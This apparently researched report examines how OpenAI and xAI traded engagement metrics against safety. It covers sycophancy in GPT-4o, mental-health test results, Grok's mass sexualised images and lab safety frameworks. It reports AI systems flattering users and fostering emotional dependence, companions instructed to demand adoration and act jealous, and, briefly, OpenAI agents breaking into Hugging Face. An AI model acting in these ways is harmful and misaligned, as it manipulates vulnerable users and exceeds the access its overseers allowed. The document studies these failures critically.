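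One way to choose between the readings is to ask what OpenAI would have done if a test had shown that HH was much more sycophantic than its predecessor. A smaller incident provides some evidence. In June 2025, the company withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. According to the release notes, the update was meant to improve the length of answers. OpenAI had a measure of the harm and acted on it. But it probably gave up little by withdrawing the update, since nobody has reported that the update made people use ChatGPT more.

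The decision to restore GG suggests the opposite. By then OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a serious problem, and Altman had said publicly that more than one update had it. The company still accepted some sycophancy, reportedly to improve performance in mathematics, science and coding rather than to bring users back each day. This does not show that growth came first, but it does show that knowing about the problem was not enough to make OpenAI give up a more capable model.

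The evidence for the launch fits the second reading better. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI saw a measurement of the harm and decided to accept it for the sake of growth. That only partly excuses the company, because it had been measuring return visits since 2023 and could have measured sycophancy too, as Anthropic did. Because of its priorities, by April 2025 it had a measure of return visits but not of sycophancy. Growth could then take precedence even if executives cared just as much about safety, as long as they trusted measurements more than impressions.

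A sycophancy test would not have settled the matter by itself, as Adler also suggests by asking what it would have shown. If OpenAI had used the test only to track progress, as it mostly did with its deception tests, it would have added one more number to the scorecard. To stop HH, the company would also have needed to set a limit on sycophancy and let that limit outweigh a favorable A/B test result.

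### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, as it already did with some other safety risks. These faults include hallucination (stating false information as fact), deception, unreliability and problems of personality. The company said it would block a release on the basis of indirect measurements or experts' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In its posts of 29 April and 2 May it also promised to:

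- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests
- give hands-on testing by experts more weight in the final decision
- let volunteers try some versions before launch, in an "alpha" phase
- test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback
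- let users choose between several personalities.

Under the first promise, the testers' unease would have been a valid reason to hold HH back in April. The promise still leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, because the company did not say how strong an objection has to be, who decides, or whether the Model Behavior team can stop a release against the wishes of the product team. Users in the A/B test liked HH, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. In an alpha phase, volunteers could have explained why in written comments before the launch.

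Outsiders can check the promise about announcements. In 2026 OpenAI's release notes covered even small changes, such as a January revision of the instructions that set a model's default personality. The notes are less complete on limitations. Entries from June 2025 for a voice update and the o3-pro model list them, but those for updates to ChatGPT's faster "Instant" models in February, March and May 2026 do not.

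The other promises are harder to verify. According to a July 2025 Georgetown Law publication, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check. The company later told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, according to Low's copy. It continued to train on user feedback. In a December 2025 memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and gave the top place on LM Arena as an example of what the company should achieve.

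Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but it may not solve the problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* cites Will Depue, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who also blamed short-term feedback for the flattery. That diagnosis assumes that people tire of flattery or realize it has not helped them. The British trial of warm and cold chatbots only partly supports this assumption, because the appeal of warmth faded but users still became more attached. A company that measures satisfaction by return visits would count that attachment as a success, and HH had also done well on daily return.

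## Growth targets and mental health measures at OpenAI after the GPT-4o update

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI could count how many people returned to ChatGPT each day but not how many of them were in distress. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. By October it had its first estimates of how many users showed such signs, and that month it gave staff a new target for daily active users. OpenAI published the estimates itself, while the growth targets come from press reports about internal messages.

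### A safer model that users liked less

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

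OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. ChatGPT switched models for single messages, so a subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could get a reply from a different model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" from GPT-4o's users in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

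On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. In mid-October, Sam Altman told users that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

### How OpenAI estimated distress among its users

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives the estimates below. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

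| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and good and bad replies. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. Staff then analysed a sample of conversations using a system that flags possible cases.

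Flagging these cases is difficult because they are rare. In a hypothetical example, 500 of a million users show real signs of psychosis or mania. The system correctly flags 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of the other users, or about 300 people. That makes 700 flagged users, or 0.07% of the total, and 43% of them are false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 0.06% of the other users instead, the reported rate would be 0.10%, even though the users were the same. OpenAI described this problem and warned that its estimates might "change materially", but did not publish its system's error rates. It also noted that some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows of the table cannot be added to get a total.

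The estimates measure prevalence, not harm that ChatGPT caused. Some people with psychosis would use a chatbot even if it had no effect on them. To find out whether GPT-4o made matters worse, researchers would need at least a comparable figure from before or during the spring of 2025, when OpenAI was not measuring prevalence. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5 to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That figure does not contradict OpenAI's, because most people prone to delusions will show no sign of one in a given week.

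### What fell by 65%

OpenAI also estimated that, in difficult conversations in live use, the October update reduced the rate of replies that broke its mental health guidance by 65% compared with the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI did not publish the rates themselves. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad replies. OpenAI counted any reply that did not "fully comply", so the figure may combine minor lapses with dangerous ones.

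OpenAI measured the improvement in two other ways. In automated tests, a language model graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared over 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. The table shows the fall in bad replies measured by each method. The figures for the automated tests are calculated from the scores OpenAI published.

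| Area | Automated tests, against August GPT-5 | Live use, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement in all three areas, even though they compared GPT-5 with an older model. One likely reason is that OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which left a new version plenty of room to improve. OpenAI also used the same guides to train and grade the model, while the clinicians used their own judgement. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time; two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The improvement was probably real, since it appeared with all three methods, but its measured size depends heavily on who did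 the grading.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the scores behind two of the automated results. A system card is the report on safety tests that OpenAI publishes with a model. The August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 27.3% of the mental health cases and 50.7% of the cases on emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI calculated these scores after releasing that version, because neither test existed at the time. It then made both tests a standard part of its safety review before each release.

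### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

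The target of 5% growth in two or three months was modest by ChatGPT's own standards. Its weekly users had risen from about 500 million in April to 800 million in late 2025, an average of roughly 7% a month. Growth had probably slowed sharply if OpenAI had to declare an emergency to meet the target. Turley's remark about the safer version is more important because it connects a safety improvement with disappointing use. None of the employees' accounts includes an instruction to weaken a safeguard, but staff who had to meet the target had a reason to make the model warmer.

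OpenAI had used the same alarm for safety in the spring, when it declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and assigned more resources to the problem, according to Low's copy of the Wall Street Journal article on OpenAI's race with Google.

In early December Altman declared a "code red" after Google's new Gemini 3 model beat OpenAI's on LM Arena, the public voting site. In a memo, he told staff to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. The first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. Altman also wanted more personalisation, in which ChatGPT draws on past conversations and can mirror a user's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that this feature worsened some users' mental health problems.

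An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company carefully balances user feedback with "expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing". She said this lets the company make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. She did not say what happens when users and experts disagree, as they had over the April update.

The Journal also reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, so they could improve it. The Journal did not report that these employees were worried about safety.

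### Whether the new tests can stop a release

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, during the push for more daily users and about two weeks after announcing the new tests. It described one of the two versions, GPT-5.1 Instant, as more conversational than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both versions did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Instant also did slightly worse on the mental health test, but it did better than the August version of GPT-5 on both tests.

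By then, OpenAI had also begun to measure bad replies during A/B tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, with high statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to do worse, with low confidence. OpenAI released both and said it was investigating further.

It is hard to be confident in the results of such a test. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version and another 100,000 keep the old one. At a prevalence of 0.15%, about 150 people in each group would show signs of heightened attachment. If 15 of the 150 using the old version received a bad reply, compared with 20 of the 150 using the new one, the number would be a third higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

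The outcome therefore depends on how missing evidence is treated. GPT-5.1 Instant would probably have failed Spotify's guardrail rule because the margins of error were so wide. OpenAI in effect treated emotional reliance as a deterioration metric, so the uncertainty did not block the release.

The growth campaign did not necessarily make each new model less safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares four Instant models on a harder test, in which simulated users hold long conversations and try to draw out bad replies. The table shows the share of replies that followed OpenAI's policies.

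| Area | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 81.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 97.6% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| Self-harm | 84.2% | 97.6% | 92.4% | 91.3% |

GPT-5.2, the model that executives refused to delay during the code red, did better than GPT-5.1 in all three areas. (OpenAI tested the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the one it first released.)

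GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, had the lowest score of the four on emotional reliance. The share of bad replies rose from 0.5% to 3.7%, but OpenAI reports that the change was not statistically significant. With 1,000 independent replies per model, a change that large would be very unlikely by chance, so the test must have been small, or the bad replies must have come from a few conversations that went wrong repeatedly. OpenAI did not see an increase in bad replies in its online experiments and said it would look into the difference.

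A statistically significant decline in test results does not automatically stop a release. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor in tests on gore and sexual content. OpenAI released it with an additional safeguard against graphic sexual content and further restrictions for users the company believed to be under 18.

A voice model also did worse on emotional reliance in one test. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) reports that its score fell from 88% to 82% on difficult cases from real users, again not a statistically significant change, and rose from 72% to 91% on artificial ones. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the launch for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity risks, and the risk of AI improving itself, but not for emotional reliance.

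OpenAI's managers can hold back a model because of these tests, and the company promised in May 2025 to block releases over faults in behaviour. But the GPT-5.1 and GPT-Live cards give no score below which OpenAI must block a release. The company has set stricter conditions for its staff's use of coding agents. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" tests of whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, which OpenAI requires before staff can use Astra models widely for coding. It introduced these tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

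If tests before launch are imprecise, OpenAI has to rely more on noticing problems afterwards. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reads ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

OpenAI has also tested whether users prefer replies with or without "safety summaries", a feature developed as part of its work on recognising risks that become clear only over time. It found no meaningful preference in everyday chats. Such tests are useful for checking whether a safeguard annoys people who don't need it. But because OpenAI didn't have to choose between safety and popularity in this case, the result doesn't show which the company would have prioritised.

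The tests continued to expand in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI included the test in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for the model GPT-6.1 Terra.

Some outside evidence suggests that the models improved. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems from several companies. It found that newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still responded poorly to less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real conversations to make the test more realistic.

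### The retirement of GPT-4o

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It cited dwindling use, saying that only 0.1% of users still talked to the model each day. The Journal article republished by To Vima reported another reason. According to people briefed on the decision, officials had said in internal meetings that the company found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models.

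The remaining users were few but devoted, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions about GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that talking with the model had kept him from attempting suicide. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, said that most of the 300 cases of delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. Altman had said in October that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want.

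The 0.1% figure understates how many people would have used GPT-4o if they could. Only those paying at least $20 a month had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, OpenAI risked little growth by removing it, because if all of that 0.1% had left permanently, the loss would have been a small fraction of the 5% gain it had sought in the autumn.

OpenAI had more to lose commercially when it first tried to retire GPT-4o, in August 2025. Many more people were using the model then, and the company restored it for paying users soon after they objected. By February, OpenAI had newer models with adjustable warmth, and the risk of lawsuits had grown. A California judge had just consolidated 13 cases over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the plaintiffs, said OpenAI should have acted faster.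 Safety reportedly counted against the model, but only after the commercial cost of removing it had become small.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

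The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. They also allege that the company rushed out successive releases without enough safety testing, despite warnings from whistleblowers.

Parts of the allegation about sycophancy match the published accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and chose the April update, but those accounts don't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become dependent. The main charge could succeed without proof of that intent because it concerns what the company told the public about safety. For models released after October 2025, OpenAI can no longer say that it lacked a measure of emotional reliance. It released GPT-5.1 Instant knowing that results on that measure might have worsened, though it also published those results.

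OpenAI's most relevant public comment came in February, before the October suits, and concerns the private cases. A spokeswoman called them "incredibly heartbreaking situations" and said the company continued to improve ChatGPT's ability to recognise and respond to distress. OpenAI has also said that it does not optimise for time spent and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

On the day the eight states sued, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco. The group expects these to join the consolidated California cases. As of 18 October, the state claims were due to proceed in parallel in nine state courts, and no court had ruled on the allegations in the eight new suits.

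## Grok and the "user active seconds" metric

OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but Elon Musk reportedly made time spent a goal at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. The main source is a Washington Post investigation from February 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X, along with people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some sources spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. Musk and xAI did not answer the reporters' questions.

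Musk founded xAI in 2023. It bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since bought xAI.

### What the metric counts

Two people said Musk championed "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting as a precise measure of how long people spent talking to Grok. The Post did not publish a formula for it.

Musk had already used a similar number at X. Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk’s new ‘user seconds’ metric is another curious chapter*, reports that Musk posted a seven-day average of 360.7 billion user seconds, or about 100 million hours, and called the measure the "hardest to game". A source at X explained that a bot counts as a daily user as long as it is logged in, so measuring seconds has an advantage over counting daily active users. Robison objected that the number was hard to compare with other companies' figures and that it favoured a network whose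 remaining users were mostly its heaviest.

An invented example shows how the metrics can diverge. Each day, 1,000 people use a chatbot, each for one two-minute conversation of four messages. The company then adds a flirtatious companion. In response, 100 people leave, another 100 start talking to it for an hour and exchanging 40 messages a day, and the other 800 carry on as before.

| Metric (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
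|---|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Turns per session | 4 | 8 | +100% |
| User active seconds, all users | 120,000 | 456,000 | +280% |

The companion fails when measured by daily active users but does very well when measured by user active seconds, although 79% of those seconds now come from 11% of users. Turns per session also rises, but it would miss much of the time spent by someone who listens to long spoken replies and seldom answers.

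### What reportedly changed in 2025

In the spring of 2025, xAI asked members of its human data team, which helps shape Grok's replies, to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual and violent material. The Post obtained a copy. After Musk left his government role in May, he was constantly at xAI's offices and pressed staff to make Grok more popular, as it then ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store.

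Within weeks xAI released Ani, a sexualised anime-style companion. The Post found and verified Ani's instructions in the source code of Grok's website. They included "You expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and directions to be possessive and extremely jealous. xAI instructed another companion to "toss in a fun question or a random story" if the conversation stalled. Chai had used a reward model to find replies that kept people talking, whereas xAI wrote that aim into the instructions.

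xAI also changed how staff handled sexual material in training. It had originally told people on several teams to skip such material, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By the summer, according to two people, that rule had changed. One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. That is one employee's impression, not a measured rate.

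In August xAI launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a complaint against Musk's companies, alleges that the output of non-consensual sexual images grew after xAI made the tool free to all users that month, and grew much faster after an upgrade in November.

Two people told the Post that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. These teams also struggled to figure out whom to contact at xAI. X usually found child abuse material by comparing images with a database of known ones, a method that doesn't catch newly edited photos.

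xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, against dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Its job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size is better evidence of xAI's priorities than of who should have stopped the sexual images. A small group of senior leaders was responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

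### The images of January 2026

In December 2025 xAI built its editing tools into X. A user could tag Grok's account under a stranger's photo and ask it to put the woman in a bikini, and the account would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Musk's post probably helped the trend spread, but the tool was new and its use might have grown quickly anyway.

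The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit group. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), it took a random sample of 20,000 from over 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly on X, then classified them with the help of AI. The period was 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts, which were 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that probably showed children. CCDH scaled these up to the full total:

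- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images
- 101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

Sampling error alone makes the total uncertain by only about 1%, but the figure for children could plausibly lie anywhere between 19,000 and 28,000.

CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more. It covered any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's bikini picture would qualify. CCDH also did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, so the 3 million is not a count of non-consensual images. But the sample left out everything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, where WIRED found much more explicit material.

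CCDH has long criticized Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and Musk's side appealed. But two other analyses also found a very high share of such images. One was *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics.

| Analysis | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
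| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their estimate of 1.8 million sexual images of women is the safer figure to use as a minimum.

### Whether the metric explains the looser limits

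Nobody has published an experiment showing that looser limits raised user active seconds, and xAI has not admitted loosening them for that purpose. The evidence for the link comes from former employees, who described the sexual content as part of the push for popularity, and from the documents the Post obtained.

The evidence is strongest for the companions, because they were explicitly instructed to hold users' attention, which user active seconds measures. The waiver is weaker evidence, because a company also needs staff to look at disturbing material to filter it out. xAI also sent the waiver weeks before Musk left government, while the Post places his campaign for the metric mainly after he left. For image editing, none of the sources described a decision in which managers weighed a safeguard against the user active seconds it would lose.

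Average daily downloads of Grok's app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he didn't mention the images. Musk celebrated the app's rise in the rankings. But publicity about the scandal may account for many of the downloads, and a rise in January cannot show why xAI had changed its rules the previous summer.

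Musk may instead have wanted fewer restrictions on principle. From the start, he promoted Grok as an edgy, "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he considered "woke". Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told the Post that he used to show her messages telling engineers to make Grok more "based", a slang term of approval for defying polite opinion. (She is in a custody dispute with him and has sued xAI over sexualised images of herself.) In a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, xAI said it had developed Grok to answer "without regard to political correctness", according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. That lawsuit concerns political and racial bias, not sexual images.

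This principle could explain why xAI allowed adult nudity, and X had permitted pornography long before Grok. It does not explain why a companion would act jealous or fill a lull in the conversation. Musk's dislike of restrictions and his wish for more users most likely supported the same decisions, so he had little reason to choose between them.

Meta and OpenAI weighed growth forecasts or test results against safety concerns. OpenAI, for example, released HH despite its experts' doubts because users in a test had liked it. xAI's leadership reportedly chose the looser limits openly, without needing a test result to outweigh a safety review. Better safety measurements would have helped at xAI only if someone could have enforced a limit against Musk's wishes.

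### xAI's response and the new restrictions

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account in early January acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot answers users through that account, so the post may not be a company admission. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images". That could be true even if CCDH's estimate is right, because CCDH also counted children in underwear or swimwear. Musk also said that Grok's operating principle was to obey local law and that the company fixed any bug that "adversarial hacking" exposed.

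On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but critics accused X of charging for abuse. On 14 January, X barred everyone from asking the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. X and xAI also promised to block such images where they are illegal, including in the Grok app. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make the images in the app. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff.

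Five months later, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to a WIRED investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly.

The companies have increasingly placed responsibility on users. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that xAI sued a South Carolina man in July for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse images. In November X's safety team said that such content had no place on X or in Grok and that users had deliberately evaded the safeguards. This defence fits people who followed the guides, but it is less convincing for January, when a plain request in a public reply was often enough.

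### Regulators and courts

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. The same month, 35 American attorneys general told xAI in a letter that it had to do more than switch off the tools it had created and let "run rampant for a time" (quoted in Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*).

The longer investigations have been slow. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened one on 12 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content and of harm to children. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in October.

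The European Commission began its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. It had announced no outcome by 3 December, when the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) criticised X's three annual risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. None of the reports assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Requiring a company to measure harm separately from growth achieves little if it can leave its riskiest product out of the assessment. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week as Vergnolle's article.

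French police searched X's Paris office in February as part of a wider inquiry that also covers X's algorithms. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May, the prosecutor put investigating judges in charge and asked them to place Musk and xAI under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Vergnolle also cites a Le Monde report that prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, which would be another motive.

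In the United States, Baltimore sued in March, and Virginia and Oregon followed on 23 November. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges the defendants removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. His claim is close to the former employees' account, but it remains an allegation.

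Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. The maximum penalty for each wilful violation is $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). As of 2 December, neither court had ruled on the allegations. Either state could win without proving that xAI loosened its limits to raise user active seconds.

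## Safety thresholds and the power to stop a release in AI labs

A safety limit does little if nobody can enforce it against the head of the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each tried to separate some safety decisions from commercial ones. Each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it must do when a model has them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given bodies outside their management some power over safety.

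These arrangements deal mainly with catastrophes such as biological attacks. None of the frameworks has a threshold for sycophancy or emotional dependence, so the faults of HH, the GPT-4o update of April 2025, would not have crossed any of their thresholds. The labs publish their policies but reveal much less about how they applied them to particular releases.

### What the frameworks test and who judges

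OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The current version dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a new, highly dangerous threat.

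Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can accept them or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies by outside experts. If the group decides that a model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing the model. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. The framework does not yet specify adequate ones, so OpenAI would have to stop developing the model.

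The group judges whether safeguards are sufficient by considering the model's capabilities, the dangers they create, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. These criteria do not include product metrics, so an expected 5% rise in daily use would not count in a model's favor. But the group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and can act without the group.

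Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), current since July, has four thresholds. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic training, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast, plausibly because of automation.

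Anthropic assesses these risks in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months instead of with each model. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

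The report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This test is closer to a weighted score than a fixed limit, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a given risk. The policy refers to benefits to the world, not to revenue or users, but gives no way to measure them. An executive who believes the world gains when more people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could count growth as a benefit.

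Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The latest version Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, from April 2026. The company says it checks whether a model has reached these levels throughout the model's life. When a model reaches one, staff prepare safeguards and write a safety case, a reasoned argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before general release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critical review, welcomes several of the version's changes but finds the new governance section thin. It also objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

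All three labs therefore leave the first decision about a threshold to their own people. Outside testers may supply evidence, but they do not decide whether it is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's framework, though more sensibly structured than before, "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not say how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

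### Manipulation, sycophancy and emotional dependence

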